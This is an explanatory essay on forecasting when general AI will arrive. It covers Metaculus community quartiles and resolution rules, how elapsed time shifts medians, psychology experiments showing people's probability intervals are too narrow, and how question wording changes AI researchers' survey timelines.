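| Weakly general AI | 23 September 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 1 November 2029 |
| General AI | 26 March 2028 | 8 November 2030 | October 2036 |

The lower and upper quartiles are the 25th and 75th percentiles. In February 2026 the forecast for the general question had been 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033, so its median moved earlier by more than two years in eight months. The weak question's lower quartile was already a month in the past.

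### From many curves to one

A Metaculus forecaster builds a distribution from up to five bell-shaped curves, choosing the position, width and weight of each. Metaculus then combines all current forecasts into a "Community Prediction", which is based on the median forecast and gives recent forecasts more weight.

One way to combine whole forecast curves is to take the median at each date, which produces a complete cumulative curve. Suppose five equally recent forecasters give general AI a 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. The median for that date is 30%. The average is 42% because it depends on how extreme the two highest forecasts are, whereas the median would still be 30% if the 90% became 99%.

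The quartiles come from the combined curve, so they describe uncertainty about the date rather than the range of opinion among the roughly 1,900 forecasters.

The combined curve can also move when nobody revises a forecast. Metaculus illustrates this with a yes-or-no question. Alex says 80% and Bailey says 60%, so the Community Prediction starts at 70%. It falls to 60% when Cedar joins with 20%, then to 50% when Bailey withdraws. On a chart, this looks like a steady loss of confidence.

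### What counts as arrival

For the weak question, a single system must pass four tests. One is a Turing test, in which judges talk with the machine and try to tell it from a person. The system must meet the standard for the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that has since ended. The other tests cover common-sense puzzles about pronouns, school mathematics and the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent.

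The general question adds a robotic task, the assembly of a model car. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the play-money betting site Manifold, lists this task along with a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes text, images and audio. An AI that could do every desk job but could not assemble the car would not count, although it would meet many definitions of AGI.

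A developer can satisfy the general question by demonstrating the system or by making a credible statement that it meets the criteria. Otherwise a small committee can decide by majority vote. The question resolves to the day the developer announced the system and its abilities, even if the committee votes years later. The forecast is therefore for the date of an announcement that is eventually accepted as meeting the criteria, which may not be the date when the technology first existed.

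A quartile can lie in the past because a forecaster who thinks some existing system would pass all four weak tests, if anyone ran them, should put probability on past dates. Some of that probability may also come from people who forecast long ago and never updated.

Both questions have an open upper bound, so forecasters can put probability beyond the last date on the scale. In August 2025 the weak question had 2.3% after the year 2200, and the general question had 1.4% after 2199. These percentages cover both later dates and the possibility that AGI never arrives. They have little effect on the quartiles. Without the 2.3%, the weak question's median would have been about a month earlier and its upper quartile about five months earlier. With a closed bound, a forecaster who thought AGI might never arrive would have had to assign that probability to some year before 2200.

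That these shares are small is weak evidence about "never". Nobody will learn before 2200 whether these forecasts were right, so forecasters have little reason to think hard about them. The shares are also far below the 20% chance that the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave to there being no agreed AGI before 2100, although that forecast concerns a different event with a much earlier cutoff.

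### Four equal parts

The three dates for the general question divide the future into four periods, each with a 25% chance:

- up to 26 March 2028, which is 17 months
- from then to 8 November 2030, a little over two and a half years
- from then to October 2036, about six years
- everything after October 2036, including "never"

Imagine four tickets, one per period, each paying $100 if general AI arrives in that period. Anyone who accepts the curve should value the tickets equally, at $25 each. It helps to imagine that someone who already knows the date settles them today, since some could otherwise take decades to pay and money may be worth something very different after AGI.

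Combining tickets gives two bets at even odds. The first is whether the date falls before or after 8 November 2030, and a reader who prefers "before" thinks the median is too late. The second is whether it falls inside or outside the interval from March 2028 to October 2036. A reader who is indifferent on the first bet but strongly prefers "outside" on the second accepts the median but thinks the interval is too narrow, which the first bet alone would not show.

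The forecast also puts a lot of probability outside the interval, giving 2027 alone as much as all the years from late 2030 to late 2036.

The Manifold copy displays an expected year, which is an average rather than a median, and at one point that year was 2036. A lognormal curve with the October 2026 Metaculus quartiles has its median in 2030 and its average in 2038. Two sites could therefore display very different years for the same distribution.

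### Why a quiet year moves the median

If the event hasn't happened yet, the forecaster can rule out the dates that have passed and raise the probabilities of the remaining dates in proportion, so that they again add up to 100%. Because this always removes the earliest dates, the median moves later.

In the example with a median of 6 years and a log-spread of 1, the chance of arrival within three years was 24%. If three years pass without arrival, the new median is the point that splits the remaining 76% in half. This is the 62nd percentile of the original curve, 8.2 years after the start. The 50% interval moves from 3.1–11.8 years to 5.1–14.5 years, both measured from the start.

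| Quiet years so far | Chance, at the start, of waiting this long | Median, counted from the start | Median wait still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6.0 years | 6.0 years |
| 1 | 96% | 6.3 years | 5.3 years |
| 3 | 76% | 8.2 years | 5.2 years |
| 6 | 50% | 11.8 years | 5.8 years |
| 10 | 30% | 16.7 years | 6.7 years |
| 20 | 11% | 29.1 years | 9.1 years |

The last column shrinks for two or three years and then grows. A long wait without AGI is evidence that the true wait is one of the long ones in the tail, and after ten years this outweighs the time that has passed. A forecaster who said "six years" at the start and says "nearly seven" a decade later may be using exactly the same distribution, updated only on the fact that AGI hasn't arrived.

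### Sixteen months later in eleven months

On 31 August 2025 the weak question had a median of 19 April 2027. By 26 July 2026 the median was 23 August 2028. It had moved 16 months later in 11 months, which looks as if the community had become more pessimistic.

The width of the original curve determines how much of this shift the quiet months explain. In August 2025 the median wait was just under 20 months. With a log-spread of 1, eleven quiet months should move the median by about 8 months, leaving another 8 to explain. With a log-spread of 1.5, waiting alone should move it by about 19 months, more than it actually moved.

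Metaculus gave a lower quartile of 9 January 2026 and an upper quartile of 5 June 2030, which were then 131 and 1,739 days away. For a lognormal curve, the log-spread is the logarithm of the ratio of those waits divided by 1.35, which gives 1.9. On that curve, the quiet months alone should have moved the median by about 31 months. The fit is rough because the early half of the real curve is more stretched than the late half. Fitting each half separately reduces the estimate to about 25 months.

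Either way, the 16-month shift is smaller than the community's forecast implied. Something pulled the median earlier over those 11 months and partly offset the effect of waiting. A reader who saw only the two medians would have concluded that something had pushed the forecast later.

This calculation assumes everyone agrees that no qualifying system had arrived by July 2026. If some forecasters thought an existing system might already qualify, they had less probability to remove, and their doubt about the criteria explains part of the missing shift.

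### What else moves the curve

Archived versions of the two questions show that the forecasts shifted several times in ways that the passage of time cannot explain. The table gives the 50% interval in brackets where one is available.

| Date of display | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 11 Dec 2026 (10 Sep 2025 – 5 Oct 2029) | 2031 |
| August 2025 | 19 Apr 2027 (9 Jan 2026 – 5 Jun 2030) | Jul 2032 (28 Nov 2027 – Dec 2041) |
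| 20 October 2025 | 9 May 2027 (26 Jan 2026 – 23 Jul 2030) | Oct 2033 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 Oct 2027 | Jun 2033 (13 Oct 2028 – Jun 2045) |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 Jun 2028 (11 Nov 2026 – Mar 2032) | Feb 2033 (20 Mar 2029 – Jun 2041) |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 Aug 2028 | Oct 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 Sep 2027 (23 Sep 2026 – 1 Nov 2029) | 8 Nov 2030 (26 Mar 2028 – Oct 2036) |

News is the obvious cause, and it must explain much of the change in the last row. Time passing without AGI can only push a median later, yet between July and October 2026 the weak median moved almost a year earlier and the general median about two years earlier. In June, Metaculus still showed a general median of February 2033. The October medians also predate the November report on Anthropic that moved Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts.

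In autumn 2025 the median on Metaculus's general AI question moved the other way, from July 2032 to October 2033 in about ten weeks. The lower quartile was still more than two years away, so ten weeks without AGI removed very little probability. Either forecasters had changed their minds or different forecasters had become active. Kokotajlo and Lifland also moved their medians to later dates in the same months, which makes a real change of opinion more likely.

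The weak median's jump at the end of October 2025 is harder to explain. The date became five months later in ten days, and waiting accounts for a month or two of that at most. Forecasters can vote on "key factors" behind the date on the question page (Anthony, 2020), but these don't help explain the jump. The factor with the most votes was a Chinese war over Taiwan, marked as making AI arrive earlier, and another popular one was an AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna. Chip export controls and power grid delays, listed together as one factor, had no votes.

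The jump may have come from the way forecasts age. An individual forecast on Metaculus doesn't move later as time passes, so the community median moves later only when people revise their forecasts or when recent forecasts outweigh old ones. A burst of activity can therefore bring in several months of overdue updates at once. Metaculus also lets forecasters "reaffirm" an unchanged forecast, which makes it recent again and presumably gives it more weight.

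The forecast can move because of a question's criteria, even if what AI can do hasn't changed. Metaculus administrators may clarify an open question, and if it relies on a source that no longer exists, they try to find an equivalent. This matters for the weak AGI question because it relies on the Loebner Prize, which has ended. A forecaster who expects the administrators to accept an informal chatbot study instead can reasonably move their date earlier by years.

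In December 2024 the general question was titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, but its title now refers to a "general AI system". A headline writer could describe the same curve as a forecast of AGI or of something that sounds less dramatic.

### Do the forecasts always recede?

People who distrust AI forecasts often complain that the predicted date keeps moving later as it approaches. Metaculus's weak AGI question provides some support for this complaint. Its median was 18 October 2025 when the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened. The question did not resolve by that day, and the median kept moving later.

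A median date that passes without the event is weak evidence that the forecast failed, though, because the forecasters gave that outcome an even chance. Looking only at open questions also creates a selection effect. In every date question still open, the event has not verifiably happened, so the probability on early dates has shrunk as those dates passed. The dates stop receding only when a question resolves, and resolved questions are no longer on the list.

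It helps to follow the probability of arrival by a fixed date instead of the median. In the 6-year example, the chance of arrival by year 6 starts at 50%. After three years, there is a 24% chance that the event has happened, which raises the figure to 100%, and a 76% chance that it has not, which lowers it to 34%. The weighted average of these is still 50%, so the forecaster expects no change on average. But an outsider who looks only at questions that are still open will always see the drop to 34%.

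The complaint is fair against a narrow forecast. Someone who gives a median of 6 years with a log-spread of 0.3 has a 50% interval of 4.9 to 7.3 years and puts only a 4% chance on waiting more than ten years. If ten years pass and they forecast another six years, with the same spread, they have ignored strong evidence against their way of forecasting. A milder version of the complaint applies to someone with the wide distribution in the table who still says "six years" after twenty quiet years. Their median wait should have grown to nine years unless encouraging news had arrived.

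The criticism would also be fair if the revisions were predictable. A forecaster who expects to push their date back next year, by more than the passage of time alone would justify, should push it back now. Zvi Mowshowitz made the opposite version of this criticism in November 2026, when he wrote that many people who were suddenly moving their dates earlier were making up for a failure to update months before. The AI Futures Project had subtitled its April update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", which is at least the right standard to judge it by.

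The weak question passes this test. At the end of October 2026, the median of the December 2024 forecast was only six weeks away. Anyone who had kept that forecast and ruled out the months that had passed without the event would have removed almost the whole first half of it, moving the median close to the old upper quartile, around the middle of 2029. The community's actual median was September 2027, nine months later than in the December 2024 forecast, whereas ruling out those months alone would have made it about two and a half years later.

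Part of that gap comes from the quarter of the probability that lies in the past. For a reader who is sure that no system had yet met the criteria, removing that quarter moves the median to 2028. That is still well before 2029, so the news since December 2024 has on balance brought the forecast date closer. The general question's median has also moved closer over a longer period, from about 50 years away in 2020.

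Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared other forecasts from the period with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. His comparison mainly covers test scores and company revenue, so it is weak evidence about when a robot will assemble a model car. It does weaken the idea that AI forecasters as a group always predict progress too early.

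The resolution rules could still change how accurate the weak question's past medians turn out to be. If Metaculus decides in 2028 that a system announced in late 2026 met all four tests, the question will resolve to the announcement date. The December 2024 median, 11 December 2026, would then have been almost exactly right, and the later medians that seemed to correct it would have been less accurate.

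## Laboratory tests of 50% and 90% intervals

Most forecasters, unlike Metaculus users, estimate intervals in their heads, and nobody can yet check those intervals for AGI. Psychologists have tested the same skill on questions with known answers. They ask people for 50% or 90% ranges and count how many contain the true answer. The share is usually well below the stated percentage.

### The Harvard experiment

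Much of this research goes back to *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, which Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa of Harvard circulated as a draft in 1969 and published in 1982. Their subjects were students who already knew the basics of decision analysis. Each student estimated the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and two extreme values for ten unknown quantities, such as the share of respondents who preferred bourbon to Scotch. In a later classroom version, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Alpert-Raiffa Experiment*, students are given the median Boston Red Sox salary in 1998, $1 million, and estimate the 25th and 75th percentiles of the median salary in 2008.

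Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips reviewed this and a dozen similar studies in *Calibration of Probabilities* (1976). About a third of the true values fell inside the Harvard students' 50% intervals. One group gave 1st and 99th percentiles, and 46% of the true values fell outside that range, when only 2% should have.

Students apparently gave much the same kind of range regardless of the instructions' exact wording or the chance of a miss they allowed. Another group gave the 0.1th and 99.9th percentiles, a range that should miss the true answer once in 500 questions, and missed it 40% of the time. Students who gave the "minimum possible" and "maximum possible" values missed 47% of the time, and those who gave "astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values missed 38%.

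Alpert and Raiffa then tried giving people feedback. Three more groups answered ten questions, received a report on their results and a plea to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" (fractile is another word for percentile), and then answered ten new questions.

| Students | Inside the 50% interval | Outside the 98% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two business-school groups, before feedback | 33% | 39% |
| The same groups, after feedback | 44% | 23% |
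| A class from other departments, before feedback | 36% | 21% |
| The same class, after feedback | 43% | 9% |
| Perfect calibration | 50% | 2% |

One round of feedback removed more than half of the error in the 50% intervals. The 98% intervals improved too, but they still missed several times as often as they should have.

Later studies came closer to real forecasting, and the intervals were still too narrow. Brown (1973) asked 31 people to forecast 14 quantities, such as the consumer price index for December 1970, and gave them extensive historical data for each. For 11 of the 14, the true value fell between the lowest and highest past values. The other three had risen or fallen steadily, and a simple extrapolation would have come close. Even so, 42% of the true values fell outside the 98% intervals.

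The problem also gets worse the further ahead people forecast. In a production-planning game that Pickhardt and Wallace ran with 32 graduate students, 7% of outcomes fell beyond the students' extreme percentiles when they forecast one simulated day ahead, 24% at two days and 32% at three. Practice over the game's 17 days didn't help. It also did little for an expert who predicted attendance for 175 programmes at two cinemas over more than a year and learned the results throughout. His 50% intervals contained 37% of the outcomes, and he showed signs of improvement only in the first few days.

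### How much too narrow

If a forecaster's errors follow a bell curve, an interval's hit rate gives its width in standard deviations. An 80% interval should extend 1.28 standard deviations on each side of the best guess. One that contains the truth only 39% of the time extends about 0.51, so it is about 40% as wide as it should be.

In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found that when they asked people directly for an 80% range, it contained the correct answer 39% of the time. When they asked separately for a number that people were 90% sure the answer was above and a number they were 90% sure it was below, the resulting range contained the answer 57% of the time. Assuming a bell curve, those ranges were still only about 62% as wide as they needed to be. Both procedures ask for the same two percentiles, so the difference came from how people were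 asked rather than what they knew.

Some of the shortfall in a hit rate can come from inconsistent widths. Suppose someone's 80% intervals are the right width on average, but half of them are half the right width and the other half are one and a half times the right width. The narrow ones contain the truth 48% of the time and the wide ones 95%, for an average of 71%, because widening an interval adds fewer hits than narrowing it by the same amount removes. Soll and Klayman found that this effect can produce apparent overconfidence, but concluded that the main cause was intervals that were too narrow on average, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been.

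### What experts do better

Knowing the subject helps, but not with the hit rate. In McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), *Overconfidence in interval estimates: What does expertise buy you?*, 92 students at the University of California, San Diego and 43 information technology professionals gave 90% intervals for the same 40 questions. Half the questions were about the university and half about the IT industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. The instructions warned that someone with well-calibrated intervals would miss about four of the 40 questions, but people missed about 24 on average.

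On questions with a percentage as the answer, experts had a hit rate of 44% and novices 41%, a difference too small to be reliable. The experts' midpoints were closer to the truth, but their intervals were also narrower, and the two effects cancelled. The hit rate depends on how wide the intervals are compared with the typical error, so halving both leaves it unchanged.

Experts had a slightly higher hit rate than students on questions whose answer was a quantity, 43% against 36%. The difference came mostly from the students' answers about the IT industry, where the true values averaged more than 27 billion. On those questions, the students were further from the truth than the professionals but gave narrower ranges. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that novices struggle to make their ranges wide enough when the numbers are so large, and that experts and novices normally have equal hit rates.

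In a second experiment, 136 other students predicted how these people had done on the percentage questions. They expected experts' 90% intervals to contain the answer 75% of the time and novices' intervals 48% of the time. They were roughly right about the novices but greatly overestimated the experts. Readers may therefore be right to be impressed by an AI researcher's narrow interval, because its midpoint is likely to be closer to the truth, but the stated percentage deserves no more trust than anyone else's.

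### Dates that people are sure of meeting

Most of these experiments concern quantities that already have a value, like a population or a salary. Completion dates are more like AI timelines, and people misjudge them in a different way.

For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross telephoned 37 psychology students near the end of their honours theses. Each student predicted a submission date, then a date if everything went "as well as it possibly could" and another if everything went "as poorly as it possibly could".

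| Prediction | Average wait predicted | Share who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The students who finished their theses took 55.5 days on average. Four others still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the true average was longer. A "never" in an AGI forecast causes the same problem. Only 14 of the 37 students finished between their best-case and worst-case dates, and 19 finished later than their worst case. The predictions were still informative, since students who predicted longer waits tended to take longer (correlation 0.77).

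In another study by the same group, students named dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure of finishing a project. According to the essay *Planning Fallacy*, 13% finished by their 50% date, 19% by their 75% date and 45% by their 99% date.

| When the student finished | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| By the 50% date | 50% | 13% |
| Between the 50% and 75% dates | 25% | 6% |
| Between the 75% and 99% dates | 24% | 26% |
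| After the 99% date, or not at all | 1% | 55% |

Only 13% of the students finished by their median date. About half would have if their distributions had been correctly centred, so the distributions were much too early as well as too narrow. Widening them around the same medians would have corrected only the narrowness.

Buehler and colleagues traced the early dates to the way people plan. Students who thought aloud while predicting mostly described how the coming task would go and made little use of how long earlier tasks had taken. In a classroom survey, students reported finishing about two thirds of their past projects later than expected. They tended to blame those delays on one-off causes, so they saw no reason to expect another. When the researchers told students to connect their past experience with the new prediction, the optimistic bias disappeared. A step-by-step plan also assumes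 the most likely outcome at each step, and runs early for the same reason as the two-stage example in the discussion of *AI 2027*.

It's less clear that AI forecasters share this bias. In the last of the 1994 experiments, people who predicted when somebody else would finish chose dates that were too late. Most people who forecast AGI are also predicting other people's projects, though a company executive who predicts when their own laboratory will build it is in the same position as the students who predicted their own work. One experiment with student assignments can't settle which way outside forecasters lean, but it is a reason not to add years automatically to every AI date on the assumption that projects always run late.

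### Why the ranges are too narrow

One explanation is that people judge the spread of possible answers from the few cases they can remember. Juslin, Winman and Hansson (2007), in *The Naïve Intuitive Statistician*, argue that people treat such a small sample as if it represented the whole. If a person recalls *n* comparable cases at random and uses the lowest and highest as the ends of an interval, that interval contains, on average, (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) of the full distribution. Four cases give 60%, and it takes 19 cases to reach 90%.

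The same formula applies to the 50% interval. The middle half of eight recalled cases extends from the third to the sixth and contains, on average, three ninths of the distribution, or 33%, which matches the hit rate of the Harvard business students before feedback. But the same students' 98% intervals contained 61% of the answers, which is about what the formula predicts for four recalled cases, not eight. Either something else narrows the extreme percentiles, or the cases that come to mind are more alike than a random sample would be.

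Another explanation is anchoring, in which people start from a best guess and don't adjust far enough outward. Pitz (1974) supported a version of this. He had six people divide the possible answers to each question into three parts they judged equally likely. A few days later, they chose among bets based on their own numbers and strongly preferred the middle part. Since their middle parts were too narrow, they should have preferred the outer ones. Pitz suspected that the most likely value had too much influence on their choices.

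Selvidge (1975) found that people estimated the 1st and 99th percentiles better when they gave the median and quartiles first. The true value fell outside those extremes 8% of the time in that order, and 16% of the time when people gave the extremes first. This suggests that starting from the middle is not the main problem.

Pitz's bets also cast doubt on the check of comparing bets on the inside and the outside of a 50% interval. Hession and McCarthy (1974) urged 37 graduate students to make sure that their 50% intervals captured half of the probability, and learned from talking to them afterwards that in most cases the check had led them to narrow the interval. The students' 50% intervals contained 25% of the answers, fewer than the Harvard students' intervals, and 47% of the answers fell outside their 98% intervals. The check can expose an interval that doesn't match the forecaster's own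 beliefs, but if those beliefs are too narrow, an interval that matches them will be too narrow as well.

People may also prefer an informative range to a safe one. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of a house that sells for $525,000 after one adviser estimated $480,000 to $520,000 and another $200,000 to $800,000. Only the second range contains the price, but many buyers would still find the first adviser more useful. Yaniv and Foster found in the 1990s that people care about both accuracy and informativeness when they produce ranges and when they judge them.

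In *The Case for Overconfidence is Overstated*, Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern object that people look far more overconfident when asked for intervals than when asked in other ways. In their view, asking for an interval encourages people to give a narrower range that is less likely to be right. If so, a range that misses half the time reflects how people answer this kind of question, and the person who gave it may be much less certain than the range suggests.

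When researchers ask people how many of their own intervals contained the answer, they usually give a figure below the stated percentage but above the actual hit rate. The 136 students who predicted other people's results likewise expected 90% intervals to contain the answer only about 60% of the time.

Experiments with rewards provide evidence against the idea that people trade accuracy for informativeness. If they did, rewarding them for accurate probabilities should change the trade. Pickhardt and Wallace gave some students course credit for their answers and some students feedback from a scoring rule, but neither changed the number of misses. On balance, part of the error is answering style and part is real overconfidence. Both have the same effect on someone reading a published interval, which contains the truth less often than its stated probability. The difference matters to the forecaster,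 who may have a wider and better distribution in mind than the one they publish.

### Where people's ranges are wide enough

Some professionals give fairly well-calibrated intervals. Murphy and Winkler asked weather forecasters for percentiles of the next day's high temperature in two experiments. Their 50% intervals contained 45% and 54% of the outcomes, and their 75% intervals contained 73% and 79%. In a 1982 study by Tomassini and colleagues, professional auditors estimated account balances. Their 50% and 80% intervals were slightly too wide, and their 98% intervals contained 93% of the true values. However, both groups worked under conditions that no AGI forecaster has. The experimenters gave the auditors detailed training and a chance to revise their answers, and weather forecasters state probabilities every working day and soon see the result.

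Ordinary subjects' intervals are not always too narrow either. Pitz had people split the possible answers to each question into equally likely thirds. The middle third should have contained about 33% of the true values. It contained 23% for the populations of countries, 27% for the heights of well-known buildings and 47% for the ages of famous people, so people's ranges were too wide on the ages, a subject they knew well. On the Harvard questions about the students' own preferences, the 50% intervals contained 58% of the true values.

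A few misleading questions can therefore distort a study's result. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn about studies that ask many people a small number of questions. If one question has a surprising answer, nearly everyone's interval will miss it. This weakens any single study but can't explain the whole pattern, because different researchers using different questions kept finding hit rates well below the stated percentages.

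Don Moore and two colleagues, Ashli Carter and Heather Yang, made a more basic challenge in *Wide of the Mark* (2015). They asked people about chance events drawn from known probability distributions, so that they could compare each person's stated distribution with the correct one directly. Nobody had to know any facts. If people had a general habit of imagining distributions that are too narrow, it should have appeared here. Instead, their distributions were systematically too wide. (The students who misread rainfall ranges, in the experiment described earlier, also put too little probability near the middle.)

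The chance-event results are strong evidence against the idea that people simply cannot imagine enough spread. They suggest that the errors come from what people believe about the particular quantity. Someone who misremembers the population of Canada can put a sensible amount of spread around the wrong number and miss by a wide margin without noticing. A forecaster of AGI is in that position, because the main risk is an error in their view of how AI progress works, and there is no known distribution to compare it with. People still have low hit rates on factual questions, but the chance-event results weaken the case for widening every distribution by the same amount.

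### Probabilities for fixed values

Instead of asking people for the ends of an interval, researchers can fix some values and ask how likely they are. Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1975) gave five groups of students the same 20 quantities in different formats. Two groups stated values for given percentiles or odds. The other three judged how likely given values were, for example by stating the probability that Canada had more than 25 million people in 1973.

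| What students supplied | Inside the 50% interval | Outside the 98% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Values for given percentiles | 42% | 34% |
| Values for given odds | 53% | 24% |
| Probabilities for given values | 57% | 5% |
| Odds for given values | 47% | 5% |
| Odds on a logarithmic scale | 31% | 20% |
| Perfect calibration | 50% | 2% |

Changing the question from percentiles to probabilities cut the misses at the extremes from 34% to 5%. The memory explanation predicts this improvement. If a person recalls four comparable cases, the share of them above 25 million is the right probability on average, though a sample that small gives only a rough estimate. The range of the four cases, however, is too narrow on average. The new format may also have helped by giving people a clue, since a question about 25 million suggests that the answer is near 25 million.

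Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge (2010) developed this approach in *A Simple Remedy for Overprecision in Judgment*. Their method, SPIES (Subjective Probability Interval Estimates), divides the whole range of possible answers into bins. People give each bin a probability, totaling 100%, and the researcher calculates an interval from these probabilities. In three experiments, the method significantly reduced overconfidence compared with asking for a 90% interval, across different total ranges and bin sizes. People who had used the bins also did better when they later gave 90% intervals in the ordinary way.

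The method is easy to apply to a date. For example, a forecaster might say, without writing anything down, that their 50% interval for some milestone runs from the start of 2029 to the end of 2033, and then fill in these bins.

| Period | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2028 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028–2029 | 15% | 25% |
| 2030–2031 | 20% | 45% |
| 2032–2034 | 15% | 60% |
| 2035–2039 | 15% | 75% |
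| 2040–2059 | 15% | 90% |
| 2060 or later, or never | 10% | 100% |

The running total reaches 25% at the end of 2029 and 75% at the end of 2039, so the 50% interval runs from the start of 2030 to the end of 2039, twice as long as the forecaster's original interval. If the probability is spread evenly within each bin, the original interval contains only about 38% of it. The bins made the forecaster assign probabilities to the 2040s and to "never", which are easy to leave out when thinking only about the two ends of an interval.

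People with no firm view tend to give each bin a similar share of the probability, so a questionnaire with many bins before 2035 and one for everything after it will produce earlier dates than one with a single bin before 2035 and many after it. When Staël von Holstein (1971) had 28 participants in a weather-forecasting study divide probability among fixed bins, the 50% intervals calculated from their answers contained 27% of the outcomes, and 30% fell outside the 98% intervals. In Murphy and Winkler's experiments, experienced forecasters who stated percentiles were better calibrated than those who gave probabilities for a range of fixed width. Pitz found the reverse with college students, so the format that helps a novice may not suit someone who has practice with percentiles.

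### Widening by a set factor

Advice to widen intervals is hard to follow, because someone who knows that their intervals are usually too narrow may already have widened them and can't tell how much further to go. In December 2025, a statistician proposed avoiding this problem by separating the estimate from the widening. The forecaster first gives the range that comes naturally, with a best guess and reasonable bounds, without aiming for 50%. They then assume that it contains the truth about a third of the time, as an average person's would, and multiply its width by a fixed factor.

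On a bell curve, a central range with a 33% chance of containing the truth extends 0.43 standard deviations each way, and a 50% interval extends 0.67. The ratio is 1.56, which the proposal rounds to 1.5. Tripling the new width gives an approximate 95% interval. For a quantity that can't be negative, such as a waiting time, the forecaster should apply the factor on a logarithmic scale.

Suppose someone's natural range for a milestone is 4 to 9 years, around a best guess of 6. Each end is a factor of 1.5 from the guess. Widening the range by half on the logarithmic scale means raising that factor to the power 1.5, which gives 1.84. The 50% interval becomes 3.3 to 11.0 years, close to the 3.1 to 11.8 years of the running example, and the 95% interval is about 1 to 37 years.

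It makes sense to build the wide interval from the narrow one, because people are much worse at stating extreme percentiles than quartiles. Assuming a bell curve, the Harvard business students' 50% intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide, while their 98% intervals needed to be 2.7 times as wide. The extremes may still be too close together, though. Alpert and Raiffa tried something similar for a few students on questions about proportions. They fitted a smooth curve to each student's quartiles and median and took the extreme percentiles from it. This produced no improvement, partly because the quartiles were too close together.

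The factor of 1.5 is also an average, and Alpert and Raiffa found a lot of variation between people and between questions. After feedback, their business students' 50% intervals contained 44% of the answers and needed to be only about 1.16 times as wide to contain half. Multiplying their width by 1.5 would have raised the share to about 62%. Forecasters who have a record of their own hit rate can calculate a personal factor from it. Widening an interval also does not move its median. Only 13% of the students who predicted their project dates finished by their median date, and wider intervals would not have changed that.

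## Surveys of AI researchers: two wordings, two timelines

In laboratory studies, people asked for the probability of a given value produced different distributions from people asked for the value at a given probability. The largest surveys of AI researchers use both formats. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four waves of its survey, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each asks researchers who have published at leading AI conferences when AI will outperform people. News reports usually reduce a wave to one date, the year by which researchers see a 50% chance of this happening. The organisers calculate that year from many short answers, and it depends on how they word the question and combine the replies.

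### The same question in two forms

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports on the first wave, which 352 researchers answered. The main question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were asked to consider what is feasible, not what companies will adopt, and to ignore tasks that require being human, such as jury service.

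Some respondents give the number of years until the chance of a given AI milestone reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. Others give the probability that it happens within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both sets of answers are points on the same cumulative graph. A respondent with the graph could answer either question from it, and two large groups from the same pool of researchers should produce roughly the same curve.

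They don't. Adamczewski went back to the raw answers from the 2023 wave. This table gives the median answer to each question.

| Years after the survey | Chance, according to those who named years | Chance, according to those who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | |
| 10 | | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | | 50% |
| 50 | 90% | |

Forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2043 among researchers who named years, and in 2063 among those who gave probabilities. Naming years also produced earlier forecasts on narrower questions. For the job of a retail salesperson, the median respondent who gave probabilities put a 50% chance on automation by 2043, while about 85% of those who named years put the 50% point in or before that year.

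### How large the gap is

Grace and her colleagues found that wording affected the answers to every forecasting question in the 2016 wave and in their pilot studies. After they adjusted for region, seniority and other characteristics, researchers who named years predicted waits about 29% shorter than those who gave probabilities.

In a related survey from late 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues collected usable forecasts from 296 researchers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports the results for a somewhat easier milestone: machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. They write that naming years led to timelines 57% shorter, which is the most quoted figure, but their regression implies 43%. It predicts the logarithm of the wait, and the coefficient for naming years is −0.570. Since e^−0.570 is about 0.57, the waits were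 57% *as long*, or 43% shorter. Given the standard error, the reduction could be anywhere from about 17% to 61%. Zhang and her colleagues also ask anyone who cites these regressions to mention that none of the significant results would survive a correction for the number of comparisons they made.

That correction matters less because the effect had the same direction in the 2016, 2019 and 2023 surveys. The existence of the gap is therefore well supported, but its size is not. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of wording at 10 to 15 years when the definition stays the same, while the raw 2023 medians differ by 20 years.

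Zhang and her colleagues also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, and 49 of them answered the same form of the question again in 2019. These are their median answers about high-level machine intelligence.

| Question | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance (27 people) | 47 | 40 |
| Chance within 20 years (22 people) | 10% | 4% |
| Chance within 40 years (the same 22) | 22% | 10% |

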